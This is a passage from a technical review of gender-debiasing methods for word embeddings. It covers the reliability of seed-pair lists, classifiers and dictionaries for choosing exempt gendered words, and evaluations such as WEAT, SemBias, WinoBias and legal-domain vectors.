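In the Google News embedding, where r = 0.5, the directions from two single pairs are 60 degrees apart. The directions from two lists of ten pairs have a cosine of 0.91, so they are 25 degrees apart. If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, removing one pair's direction would leave 87% of the typical component along another pair's direction. With two lists of ten, about 42% would remain. Averaging over ten pairs therefore roughly halves what is left, but it doesn't make the lists interchangeable.

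This estimate is probably optimistic. The ten pairs aren't independent, since three are pronouns and two are family terms, and similar pairs can share errors. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from pair to pair, so it doesn't remove a difference in status that most pairs share. Hard debiasing also gives some pairs more weight than others.

Du and colleagues give evidence that pooled scores are fairly consistent. They used 23 pairs and three text collections (Wikipedia articles and two Reddit forums, on science and history). For each combination of collection and training program, they trained 32 embeddings with different random starting points. Most words and most pairs gave similar scores across training runs. Rare words were less reliable, and singular pairs such as *boy–girl* were usually more reliable than plural ones such as *boys–girls*.

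To measure consistency across pairs they used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. For n pairs it is

α = (n / (n − 1)) × (1 − the sum of the pairs' separate variances / the variance of their total)

If the pairs measure the same thing, their scores rise and fall together, and the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the separate variances. Alpha was generally at least 0.7, the usual threshold for an acceptable scale, and Du and colleagues concluded that a word's scores are generally consistent across pairs.

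This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding, though the two seem opposed. When all pairs' scores have equal variance, alpha is n r / (1 + (n − 1) r), the same formula as before, with r now the average correlation between the pairs' scores. With 23 pairs, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation of only about 0.09. Alpha describes the pooled score, which can be dependable even when the single pairs are not. This is a good argument for using many pairs.

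Du and colleagues found much less consistency between scoring rules. The pairs that gave a word its most male or most female scores under one rule often differed from those that did so under another, although the scores from any two rules correlated at 0.84 or more. They also point out that consistent scores may not be valid, since 23 pairs could consistently measure something other than gender bias.

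### How word frequency changes a pair

A neutral word can appear biased simply because the two words of a pair aren't equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the squared length of a word's vector is roughly linear in the logarithm of its frequency. If a word *w* is equally associated in the text with both words of a pair, *x* and *y*, so that *w·x* = *w·y*, its cosines with them will still differ when *x* and *y* have different lengths. *Man–woman* and *boy–girl* are fairly well matched in frequency in most collections, but the pairs in a less careful list may not be.

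Rescaling all vectors to length 1, as hard debiasing does, removes differences in length, but a word's frequency also affects its vector's direction. Wang and colleagues tested this by training GloVe on a billion words of text, then training it again after adding a second copy of sentences that contained *boy*. This made *boy* more frequent without changing the kinds of context in which it appeared.

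The difference between *boy* and *girl* changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*. Its cosines with the other pairs' differences also changed more than the cosines among those pairs. Changing the frequency of *daughter* had the same effect. So the direction that a pair gives depends partly on how often a text collection mentions each word.

A 5.8% shift in the length of one difference vector isn't large for a change as drastic as duplicating the sentences. The comparison with *man–woman* gives some idea of how much change comes from retraining alone. Wang and colleagues report the effect on individual pairs but not on the combined gender direction, which should move less because it also depends on the other nine pairs. Their finding supports matching the frequencies of seed words more than it supports distrusting the whole list.

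### Debiasing with different lists

Zhang and colleagues concluded that measures based on gender pairs aren't robust enough to use in debiasing, but they tested the measures, mostly with one pair at a time, and didn't debias any embeddings. Testing whether the choice of list changes the debiased vectors requires removing each list's gender direction separately from the same embedding and comparing the results.

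In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) computed one gender direction from gendered words and another from first names. They trained GloVe on Wikipedia and kept the 100,000 most frequent words. The first direction was the main component of the differences between pairs such as *she–he*. The second was the difference between the average vectors of ten common female names and ten common male names.

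The gender directions computed from names and from words had a cosine of 0.809, so they were 36 degrees apart. That is more than the 25 degrees expected for two lists of ten with independent errors. The 25-degree estimate comes from a different embedding, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect names and words to differ systematically. Dev and Phillips found that names also carry associations with age, nationality and ethnicity.

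They projected each direction out of every word in turn, without exempting any. To test the result, they ranked professions by similarity to the average female vector and again by similarity to the average male vector, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. They ran the test once with gendered words and once with names.

| Test | Original | Word direction removed | Name direction removed |
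|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of professions, gendered words | 0.798 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| Ranking of professions, names | 0.832 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| WEAT, career and family | 1.623 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| Standard analogy test | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.584 |

Each direction did best on the ranking test built from its own kind of word. The formula at the start of this section predicts this, because removing one direction leaves part of the other. But each direction also considerably improved results on the other's test, so the worked example, in which the second bias doubled, isn't typical of the professions as a whole. The two directions did almost equally well on WEAT.

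In a third experiment, Dev and Phillips used a list of 75 gendered pairs to swap words at random in the training text, so that *he* became *she* half the time, and then trained a new embedding. Bias decreased for gendered words, whose ranking correlation rose from 0.798 to 0.983. It increased for names, which weren't on the list and whose correlation fell from 0.832 to 0.714. This method isn't projection, but the result shows that testing a debiased embedding only on the words used to debias it can miss an increase in bias elsewhere.

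The most direct comparison of lists is by Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*. They debiased three embeddings with four lists: pronouns and family terms, a longer list of gendered words that includes pairs such as *host–hostess*, first names, and all of these together. They also compared hard debiasing with a softer method based on a matrix called a conceptor. These are the WEAT effect sizes for GloVe:

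| List | Hard debiasing, career and family | Hard debiasing, maths and arts | Conceptor, career and family | Conceptor, maths and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.78 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| Pronouns and family terms | 1.24 | −0.53 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| Longer list | 1.24 | −0.60 | 0.36 | −0.52 |
| First names | 1.24 | −0.56 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| All words | 1.20 | −0.53 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The choice of word list hardly affected the results of hard debiasing. Karve and colleagues ran three WEAT tests on each of three embeddings, and the four lists gave effect sizes within 0.10 of each other in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the career and family test in fastText vectors, where the combined list gave an effect size of 1.14 and the others gave 1.45 to 1.47.

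This is the best evidence that hard debiasing gives similar results with different lists, but similar results aren't necessarily good ones. In the word2vec embedding, the association between men's names and mathematics went from 1.00 to between −1.07 and −1.17, so every list reversed the bias instead of removing it. The lists may all leave the same bias behind, as would follow from Gonen and Goldberg's argument. The paper also gives few details of its hard debiasing procedure, and steps that didn't vary with the list could account for some of the agreement.

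The conceptor results depend much more on the list. Pronouns and family terms worked best for career and family but did almost nothing for mathematics and arts. The reason probably lies in how the method uses the words. If the columns of a matrix Z are the vectors of the k listed words, the conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R = ZZᵀ/k

Here I is the identity matrix and α controls how strongly the method acts. Debiasing multiplies each word vector by I − C, which shrinks every direction along which the listed words vary, especially those along which they vary most. Hard debiasing first subtracts the vector for *he* from the vector for *she*, which cancels whatever the two words have in common. The conceptor is computed from the individual word vectors, so it also shrinks directions related to being a pronoun, a relative or a name, and these directions differ from list to list.

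Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, applied the method to BERT and several GPT models, whose word vectors change with context. The result depended on the word list, the text that supplied the sentences, and the filter that removed outlying words from the list. Sentences from the Brown Corpus, a mixed collection of formal American English, worked best, and Reddit posts worked worst. Removing outliers often helped, but cutting the combined list from about 2,000 words to 82 removed too much.

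The most robust option was to compute a separate conceptor for each list and combine them with an operation that corresponds to "or". This did better than merging the lists because it gives each list equal weight whatever its length, while in a merged list a thousand names can outweigh a few dozen pronouns. In hard debiasing, too, a list with many pairs of one kind will pull the gender direction towards whatever those pairs share.

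With the best settings for BERT, the average bias score on a sentence version of WEAT fell from 0.620 to 0.311. Yifei and colleagues used the same score to choose the settings, so some of the improvement may be due to selection. On WinoBias, the coreference test, the gap between male and female pronouns narrowed from 38.3 to 22.3 points, but the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences widened from 11.2 to 27.0. Choosing a list by its score on one test can therefore make another kind of bias worse.

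### Pairs of prompts in newer models

Researchers now use similar constructions to steer the output of generative models, with pairs of prompts in place of pairs of words. *EquiSteer* (2026) describes building a gender direction for an image generator from 126 pairs of prompts. These combine nine pairs of phrases, such as "a man" and "a woman" or "boys" and "girls", with 14 contexts, such as "on a beach" and "playing guitar". The 126 pairs therefore include only nine choices of gendered wording. Varying the context helps to cancel errors that depend on the scene, but it can't cancel errors that the nine pairs of phrases share.

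*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tests steering directions for a range of behaviours, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Different prompt styles produced different directions, and some worked better than others, though all had the intended effect on average. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired examples pointed in similar directions.

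Anyone who draws up a gender list can make the same check by computing the cosines between the pairs' difference vectors. Low values suggest that the pairs represent different things, but pairs that all share a stereotype can still have high values.

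## How well a classifier separates gendered from gender-neutral words

Hard debiasing neutralizes every word that isn't on the exempt list, so an error in the list makes it treat a word wrongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gendered words by hand and trained a classifier to find more. They reported an accuracy above 99%, a balanced accuracy of 95.12% and an F-score of 0.627. The F-score seems to indicate a much weaker classifier than the other two figures do. Later researchers found errors in the resulting list and tried dictionaries instead. In the one direct comparison, the dictionary method found more of the gendered words but also exempted more stereotyped ones.

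### From 218 words to 6,449

The researchers drew up the hand-picked list by searching WordNet for gendered definitions, using only the most frequent sense of each word. Their rule was to treat doubtful words as neutral, but they applied it inconsistently. *Deer* and *lion* are on the list, presumably because their WordNet definitions mention the male's antlers and mane. *Obstetrics* is also on the list, but clothing is not. The list includes *baritone*, *matriarch* and *mare* but omits *soprano*, *patriarch* and *mares*.

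To extend the list, the researchers trained a linear support vector machine on their 26,377 common words, with the 218 as examples of gendered words and the rest as neutral. This kind of classifier learns a vector u and a number b, and it labels a word w as gendered if

u·w + b > 0

The gender direction is little use for separating gendered from gender-neutral words, because *mother* and *father* lie on opposite sides of it and both need a positive score to be classified as gendered. Suppose *mother* is c + ag and *father* is c − ag, where g is the gender direction and c is what the two words have in common. If the classifier scores a word w as u·w + b, their average score is u·c + b, which must be positive if both scores are. The classifier therefore has to rely on the shared content c, which for many of the listed words relates to family, people or animals. This may explain some of its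 mistakes, such as labelling *blondes* as gendered by definition, which Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) found in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*.

The researchers kept their 218 hand-picked words from the 26,377 common words. The classifier added 6,231 from the rest of the 3-million-word vocabulary, for a total of 6,449. The analogies that crowd workers rated were made from the common words, so the ratings test the hand-picked list and not the classifier.

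The extended list that Bolukbasi and colleagues released with their code has only 1,441 words, so anyone who downloads it is using a different list from the one in the paper. They don't explain the difference. WEFE, a software package for embedding bias, still has a function that fetches the 2016 word sets.

### How the three accuracy figures fit together

Of the 26,377 words, 218, or 0.8%, count as gendered. A program that labelled every word neutral would be right 99.2% of the time without finding any gendered words, so an accuracy above 99% is weak evidence that a classifier separates the two groups well.

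The F-score avoids this problem by ignoring the neutral words that the classifier gets right. It combines precision, the share of flagged words that really are gendered, with recall, the share of gendered words that the classifier flags:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Balanced accuracy averages the share of gendered words labelled correctly and the share of neutral words labelled correctly. Because there are 120 neutral words for every gendered one, an error on one gendered word lowers the score as much as errors on 120 neutral words, and hundreds of wrongly flagged neutral words barely lower it.

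The researchers didn't publish the number of errors of each kind. The table shows what the figures could mean for the 26,377 words.

| Illustration | Gendered words found | Gendered words missed | Neutral words wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word labelled neutral | 0 | 218 | 0 | 99.2% | 50% | 0 |
| Precision and recall both 0.627 | 137 | 81 | 81 | 99.4% | 81% | 0.63 |
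| 95.12% right in both classes | 207 | 11 | 1,277 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0.24 |
| All three reported figures at once | 199 | 19 | 217 | 99.1% | 95.1% | 0.63 |

The last row shows that one classifier could achieve all three figures, though it would be wrong about more than half of the words it flagged. Bolukbasi and colleagues probably measured two versions. They gave the two classes equal weight and tuned how closely the classifier fits its examples for the balanced accuracy, but left that fit setting at its default for the F-score, as they did when they extended the list. The F-score is therefore the better guide to the quality of the extended list.

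Even the F-score, 0.627 ± 0.102, is imprecise. The researchers trained the classifier on nine tenths of the words and tested it on the remaining tenth, ten times over, so each test contained only about 22 gendered words. The score also measures agreement with the researchers' own list, so flagging *mares* or *patriarch* counted as an error.

It's also unclear how well the classifier did on the rarer words it was meant for. In the table's second row, it wrongly flags 0.31% of the neutral words. At that rate it would make about 9,200 mistakes in the rest of the vocabulary, more than the 6,231 words it flagged there. The error rates for common lower-case words evidently don't carry over to a vocabulary full of names, phrases and capitalized words. Bolukbasi and colleagues report no check of the words the classifier added.

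### What each kind of mistake does

If the classifier wrongly exempts a stereotyped word such as *nurse*, the word keeps its entire gender component. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, point to this as a weakness of hard debiasing, because no later step corrects the mistake.

If the classifier misses a gendered word, debiasing removes part of the word's meaning. *Patriarch* becomes neutral while *matriarch* stays female, so a program that uses the vectors has less information indicating that a patriarch is a man.

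Equalizing can repair the second mistake for words in its 52 pairs, because it gives a neutralized word a gender component again if its partner still has one. If the program has neutralized both words, the formula divides zero by zero and doesn't determine which word belongs on the female side.

How much these mistakes matter depends on the application. Some applications may not need the exemptions at all. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) examines this possibility for programs that classify biographies by occupation.

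### The nine leftover analogies

After hard debiasing, at least six of the ten crowd workers still called these nine analogies stereotyped:

- *hostess–bartender* (eight votes)
- *ballerina–dancer*, *diva–superstar*, *witches–vampires*, *salesperson–salesman*, *colts–mares* and a pair containing *ma* (seven votes each)
- *hair salon–barbershop* and *maid–housekeeper* (six votes each)

The exempt words in these analogies are *hostess*, *ballerina*, *diva*, *witches*, *salesman*, *colts*, *ma*, *barbershop* and *maid*. Any analogy left over after hard debiasing has to include an exempt word, so their presence doesn't prove that the exemptions were mistakes. *Salesman* and *hostess* are gendered by definition, and neutralizing them would remove part of their meaning. The case for neutralizing *diva* and *barbershop* is stronger, since men can be divas and women can go to a barbershop.

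The program puts the *she* word first, so in *colts–mares* it treated *colts*, which are young male horses, as the female counterpart of *mares*. *Mares* was wrongly left off the list and lost its gender component. *Colts* kept its original gender component, which must have leaned slightly female, perhaps because racing reports often mention colts and fillies together.

The analogy test also understates how much bias the exempt words keep, because the program prints only one analogy for each first word. Before debiasing, it paired *housewife* with *shopkeeper*, which nine workers called stereotyped. Afterwards it paired *housewife* with *homemaker*, which only two workers called stereotyped. *Housewife* was exempt, so the change came from *homemaker*, which had lost its female component and now differed from *housewife* mainly in gender. Similarly, *feminism–feminist* (no votes) replaced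 *feminism–conservatism* (eight votes). Such changes in pairing may therefore explain some of the drop from 29 stereotyped analogies to 9.

### A test that changes only the exempt list

Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the subtraction the same and changed only how they chose the words to debias. Their rule compares two directions. The first, b*, is the main component of ordinary gender pairs such as *man–woman*. The second, b′, is the main component of pairs from stereotyped analogies, such as *doctor–midwife*. They debiased a word w only if

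|w·b*| < |w·b′|

so that a word lost its gender component if it was more closely aligned with the stereotypes than with gender itself.

They then counted how many strongly gendered analogies remained. An analogy was strongly gendered if the difference between its two words' vectors had an inner product of at least 0.5 with the gender direction.

| How the exempt words were chosen | Appropriate analogies kept | Stereotyped analogies kept |
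|---|---|---|
| 2016 list, extended by the classifier | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Comparison of two directions | 94.9% | 36.7% |

On these figures, the 2016 list had the opposite of its intended effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that choosing the right words to debias matters as much as the debiasing itself. They found *wolf_cub* and *Au_Lait* among the words the released list exempts, and reported that *godfather* was missing.

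The new rule's result calls for caution because its second direction comes from stereotyped analogies like the ones it is supposed to remove, which gives it an advantage in this test. Somebody also had to identify those analogies as stereotyped, although Ethayarajh and colleagues call the method unsupervised.

The result for the 2016 list is also surprisingly poor. *Queen*, *king*, *sister* and *brother* are among the 218 hand-picked words, so hard debiasing shouldn't neutralize them. The paper's appendix also lists *godfather*. Crowd workers in 2016 found about as many appropriate analogies after debiasing as before. The two teams may have used different versions of the list, or their tests may have differed in some other way. The experiment is good evidence that the exempt list can greatly change the result, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

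### Looking words up in dictionaries

Kumar and colleagues argued that a classifier trained on biased vectors learns some of their bias. Their alternative is part of a debiasing method called RAN-Debias and uses dictionaries instead of vectors. It works in three stages:

1. Exempt very common function words and anything that isn't made up of letters.
2. Exempt gendered names and a seed set of terms such as *man* and *girl*.
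3. Exempt any other word if more than half of the dictionaries use a seed term to define it.

The method used WordNet and the Oxford dictionary. With only two dictionaries, "more than half" meant both, so the method neutralized a word if either dictionary omitted it or defined it without a seed term. It exempted 47,912 of the 322,636 words in a Wikipedia vocabulary, or 15%. Many of these were probably names and non-alphabetic strings.

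The classifiers were compared on 352 gendered words from lists by Zhao and colleagues and 352 neutral words, mostly occupations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Gendered words missed | Neutral words wrongly exempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (2016) | 78.8% | 97.2% | 59.4% | 143 | 6 |
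| Comparison of two directions (RIPA) | 59.4% | 60.6% | 53.4% | 164 | 122 |
| Dictionaries | 85.9% | 89.7% | 81.3% | 66 | 33 |

The dictionary method has the best accuracy because it misses fewer than half as many gendered words as the support vector machine. But it wrongly exempts 33 neutral words, while the support vector machine exempts only 6. Someone who mainly wants to stop occupations from keeping their stereotypes might prefer the older support vector machine.

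The equal numbers of gendered and neutral words also make all three methods look more precise than they would be in practice. If the dictionary method wrongly exempted the same share of neutral words in the 2016 vocabulary, it would exempt about 2,450 of them, along with 177 gendered words. The real number of neutral words exempted would probably be lower, since the definition of an occupation is more likely to mention a man or woman than the definition of *table* is.

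In Kumar and colleagues' test, Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule was barely better than guessing, although it had kept 94.9% of the appropriate analogies in its original test. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the stereotype direction is hard to determine. They also used GloVe vectors instead of word2vec and tested single words instead of analogies, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Inferring Gender*, developed a more careful dictionary method. They counted terms such as *woman* and *wife* against terms such as *man* and *husband* in the first 20 words of each of a noun's first four definitions. They labelled the noun with the more frequent gender, or as neutral if there was a tie, and took a majority vote across WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com. They labelled words ending in *-man* or *-woman* directly, with exceptions such as *human*.

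The combined method was right for 87% of 134 words chosen for their clear gender or neutrality, and for 84% of 515 nouns from Wikipedia articles. The program had labeled each of the 515 nouns as gendered based on at least one dictionary, but human annotators judged 310 of them neutral. The 84% is therefore less impressive than it looks, since answering "neutral" every time would be right 60% of the time. WordNet alone scored 63%, Dictionary.com 61%, and Merriam-Webster 82%, so a word list based on one dictionary can depend heavily on the choice of dictionary. The test also excluded gendered nouns that all three dictionaries had missed.

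Many of the errors came from the wording of the definitions:

- *Crew* came out as masculine because one of WordNet's definitions mentions a team of men in a racing boat.
- *Nurse*, *soprano* and *menopause* came out as feminine.
- WordNet defines a widow as a woman whose husband is dead, so the feminine and masculine terms cancel out.
- *Pope* can come out as neutral because a definition may take the pope's gender for granted.

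*Colt* poses a different problem because it can mean a young male horse or a make of pistol, and the method gives it one label for both senses.

Some of these are errors by one team's standard but not by another's. Bartl and Leavy treat *menopause* as neutral, partly because some people who go through it aren't women, but the 2016 list exempts it from debiasing. They also treat *bikini* as neutral, which agrees with the 2016 rule on clothing, while Kumar and colleagues, like Kaneko and Bollegala, give it as an example of a word that should keep its gender. No classifier could satisfy all four teams, so a classifier's accuracy measures agreement with one team's idea of a gendered word.

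Dictionaries also change, so the 2016 search could now produce a different list. WordNet defined a policeman as "a member of a police force", with no mention of gender, and *policeman* isn't among the 218 words. McCrae, Zhu and colleagues (2025) revised an open continuation of WordNet in *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet*. They gave *policeman* its own entry under *man*, added 317 entries in all and changed the definitions or links of more than 400 others. They also replaced most uses of a generic *he* in definitions with *they*.

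Their work also shows why word endings are a poor substitute for checking by hand. Of the 1,092 words they collected with endings such as *-man* and *-woman*, only 556 were gendered. The others included *German* and *brahman*.

### Four kinds of words instead of two

Kaneko and Bollegala objected to dividing the vocabulary into only gendered and neutral words. They used four groups: 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 stereotyped occupations. They wanted to keep the feminine association of *bikini* and the masculine association of *beard*, while removing the stereotypes attached to *nurse* and *doctor*. The gendered words came from Zhao and colleagues and the occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Two annotators chose the neutral words from the 3,000 most frequent words in English.

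The method trains one neural network to turn each vector into a debiased one and a second network to turn it back. It minimizes

L = 0.0001 × (L_f + L_m + L_g) + L_r

L_f is the error in predicting from the new vectors which words are feminine, and L_m is the same for masculine words. L_g is the sum of the squared inner products between the gender direction and the neutral and stereotyped words. L_r is the second network's error in reconstructing the original vectors, and minimizing it helps the first network keep other information.

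The formula effectively has three groups rather than four, because neither L_g nor any other term distinguishes neutral words from stereotyped ones. Including the stereotyped group still ensures that stereotyped words are among the examples of words that should lose their gender.

The method needs no separate classifier because the network applies what it learned from about 1,600 labelled words to the whole vocabulary. This avoids a yes-or-no decision about each remaining word, but the network can still make errors on words that differ from the labelled ones.

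### Whether a better exempt list gives better vectors

The usual test of whether debiasing has kept the right gender information is SemBias, a set of 440 analogy questions by Zhao and colleagues. Each question offers four word pairs: one gendered by definition (*waiter–waitress*), one stereotyped (*doctor–nurse*) and two unrelated to gender (*dog–cat*). The program picks the pair whose difference is closest to *he* − *she*, and the correct answer is the pair gendered by definition.

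RAN-Debias allows a comparison in which little besides the exempt list changes. The full method moves each non-exempt vector to minimize a weighted sum of three terms:

(1/8) × repulsion + (6/8) × attraction + (1/8) × neutralization

Repulsion is a word's average absolute cosine with those of its 100 nearest neighbours whose similarity to it seems to come from gender, as measured by indirect bias (β above 0.05). Attraction is half of 1 minus the cosine between the word's new and old vectors, so minimizing it keeps the word close to its original position. Neutralization is the word's absolute cosine with the gender direction.

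Kumar and colleagues also tested a version without repulsion. If the other two weights keep their ratio of six to one, the best position for any word with a gender component below 1/3 is exactly at right angles to the gender direction, which is where hard debiasing puts it. The two methods therefore differ mainly in which words they exempt, although hard debiasing also equalizes some word pairs.

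| Vectors | Gendered by definition | Stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | 84.3% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| RAN-Debias without repulsion | 93.0% | 0.2% | 6.8% |
| Full RAN-Debias | 92.8% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

These figures come from Kumar and colleagues. Kaneko and Bollegala give 9.5% stereotyped and 6.4% unrelated for hard debiasing, so the two numbers were probably swapped in one of the papers. Either way, the version with the dictionary-based list did much better than hard debiasing.

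The low recall of the 2016 classifier would explain this. If it misses both *waiter* and *waitress*, neutralizing removes the gender difference between them, and the choice among the four pairs becomes close to arbitrary. Kaneko and Bollegala found a possible example in 40 questions built on two definition pairs that weren't among their seed words. The original vectors gave the right answer 57.5% of the time, and hard debiasing lowered this to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The full test's 440 questions use only 22 definition pairs, and this subset uses only two, so the percentages are less precise than the number of questions would suggest.

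The better exempt list didn't further reduce the bias that Gonen and Goldberg had found among neutral words. To measure this bias, Kumar and colleagues calculated the share of each word's 100 nearest neighbours with β above a threshold, then took a weighted average across words. At a threshold of 0.05, the score was 0.038 for the original vectors and 0.015 for both hard debiasing and RAN-Debias without repulsion. The two methods also tied at the other two thresholds.

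Adding repulsion lowered the score to 0.006. In the original vectors, *mother* was the 27th-nearest neighbour of *nurse*. It fell to 71st after hard debiasing and 144th after the full method. But this score favours RAN-Debias, because the repulsion step pushes words away from the same neighbours that the score counts.

WinoBias, the coreference test, provides a more independent result. The gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences was 18.8 points with Kaneko and Bollegala's vectors, 15.7 with hard debiasing and 0.4 with full RAN-Debias. The program's average score over both kinds of sentences stayed at about 61%, as with the original vectors. Kumar and colleagues don't give a WinoBias result for the version without repulsion, so it's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the exempt list.

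### Gendered words in language models

Debiasing can also remove legitimate gender information from newer language models. *DiFair* (2023) tests whether a model avoids favouring a gender when the sentence doesn't specify one and uses the right gendered words when it does. Debiasing methods improved fairness but damaged the models' factual knowledge of gender. *GKnow* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models entangle factual gender with gender bias, which makes it hard to remove one without affecting the other. *Dual Debiasing* (2025), like the exempt list, aims to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender.

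Language models can also do the labelling. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models via Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2024) asks models how many words in a list are "definitely women". In some versions, the answer labels each word before giving the total, marking *brides* as feminine and *uncle* as not. The task is meant to measure the models' bias, not to build an exempt list, but a model could make the same errors when building one. If it labelled *nurse* as feminine, the word would be exempt and keep the stereotype that debiasing is supposed to remove.

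Researchers still use handmade lists, which can contain mistakes. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) takes its English gender words from an earlier paper. The list mostly alternates between masculine and feminine forms, but it has *businessmen* in place of *businesswoman* and *princess* in place of *princes*. A program that read the list as pairs would match *businessman* with *businessmen*, which differ in number, not gender.

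## Which gendered terms to keep in law, medicine and other languages

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose their exempt words with web search and news English in mind. Anyone who uses the same files on court judgments or hospital notes adopts their view of which words should keep a gender, which can produce absurd results. For example, their equality file pairs *prostate cancer* with *ovarian cancer*. In vectors trained on medical text, *prostatectomy* (the removal of the prostate) would lose its gender component unless somebody exempted it. Equalizing would then make it exactly as close to *ovarian cancer* as to *prostate cancer*.

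Someone adapting the exempt list to a new field has to answer three questions about each term:

- Is it gendered by fact? Prostate cancer is, because only people with a prostate can get it.
- Does the field use it in a gendered way? *Infanticide* just means the killing of an infant, but in English law only a woman can commit the offence of that name.
- Should the application ignore the association? Most burglars are men, which matters to someone planning prison places but shouldn't affect how a program assesses a particular defendant.

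Whether to keep a term's gender can depend on what the program is for. *Maternity leave* is female in fact and in employment law. A program that answers legal questions needs the term's association with women, but one that screens job applications should not use it.

### Debiasing legislation with the 2016 lists

In *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022) applied hard debiasing to legal word vectors. They started with Law2Vec, a public set of vectors trained on about 123,000 documents, mostly UK and EU legislation but with some US Supreme Court decisions. Law2Vec's training texts weren't available as a single collection, so they gathered 327,248 documents, excluding court decisions, from the UK (150,047), the EU (132,354), Australia (38,219), Canada (5,811) and Japan (817, in English translation). They trained one set of vectors on the whole collection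 and a separate set on each of its five parts.

The paper uses the ten seed pairs and the equality words from the 2016 study. It gives only *mother*, *father*, *man* and *woman* as examples of exempt words and doesn't print the full list. It tests a single set of exemptions, so its results can't show whether a legal vocabulary needs more, such as *testatrix* (a woman who makes a will).

The general lists didn't always fit. The Japanese laws contained so few of the required word pairs that hard debiasing failed altogether. Sevim and colleagues describe equalizing with a formula that averages all the equality words together instead of one pair at a time. With a single gender direction, every word on the male side of that average would receive the same vector, so *king* would become identical to *uncle*. Their program may well handle each pair separately, though.

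To measure bias, they compiled 57 words connected with crime, including *burglary*, *fraud*, *homicide* and *jail*. They accepted any word that relates to crime in at least one context, so the list also includes *complication*, *enforce* and *innocent*. Their score is 100 times the average size of these words' components along the *he*–*she* direction.

Law2Vec had the highest score of the seven sets of vectors, at 11.2, and every crime word except *complication* leaned male. Sevim and colleagues suspect that the Supreme Court decisions in the training data caused this, since accounts of real cases reflect how many men and women commit crimes. They didn't test this by removing the decisions and retraining. If they are right, some of what they measured reflects actual differences in who commits crimes, and whether to remove it depends on the application.

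In the vectors trained without court decisions, crime words leaned both ways. In the Canadian vectors, *damage* leaned male (−0.156) and *harm* leaned female (0.120), while *dangerous* leaned male (−0.160) and *harmful* leaned female (0.162). Words so close in meaning are unlikely to carry opposite stereotypes, so much of this is probably noise. The crime score ignores the sign, so it can't show that words lean in opposite directions. The newly trained vectors have 300 dimensions, and words spread evenly over that many dimensions would score about 4.6 without any stereotype.

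### What debiasing changed in the legal vectors

After debiasing, the crime words' components along the gender direction fell below 0.0000001. The method guarantees this result, as it did with the Google News vectors, so Sevim and colleagues ran two more tests. The first was Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on the 1,000 most gendered words. For the second, they trained a program to rate the strength of anger, fear, joy and sadness in a sentence, then compared its average ratings for sentences about men and women built from the same templates.

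| Vectors | Clusters matching gender, before | Clusters matching gender, after | Largest gap in emotion ratings, before | Largest gap in emotion ratings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law2Vec | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Whole new collection | 100% | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| UK | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EU | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Canada | 100% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Australia | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

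The clusters barely changed, so the objection that projection leaves bias among neutral words applies to legal vectors too. The neighbour correlation stayed almost the same in the UK and Canadian vectors and fell only slightly in the Australian and EU ones. The emotion ratings mostly became more even, but the gaps were already tiny, since the average ratings ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7.

In their last test, Sevim and colleagues set out to show that debiased vectors remain useful in legal work. They averaged the vectors of all the words in each case file from the European Court of Human Rights, then trained a classifier to predict whether the court had found a violation. They did this separately for nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and six sets of vectors. Of the 54 accuracies, 23 rose after debiasing, 20 fell and 11 stayed the same, with an average gain of about 0.1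 percentage points.

The article on private and family life is a possible exception. Accuracy on it fell for five of the six sets of vectors, by 0.2 to 2.0 points. One would expect the difference between a mother and a father to matter here, but 2 points is only about ten of the 496 test cases. The largest single drop, from 79.6% to 72.7%, was on the article on discrimination and amounts to three of 44 cases.

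The test is also weak. Sevim and colleagues trained on equal numbers of violation and non-violation cases and tested on cases left over from the larger group. For eight of the nine articles, every test case was a violation, so a program that always answered "violation" would have scored 100%. Averaging over a whole case file also dilutes the effect of any one word. The accuracies would probably be much the same with a very different exempt list.

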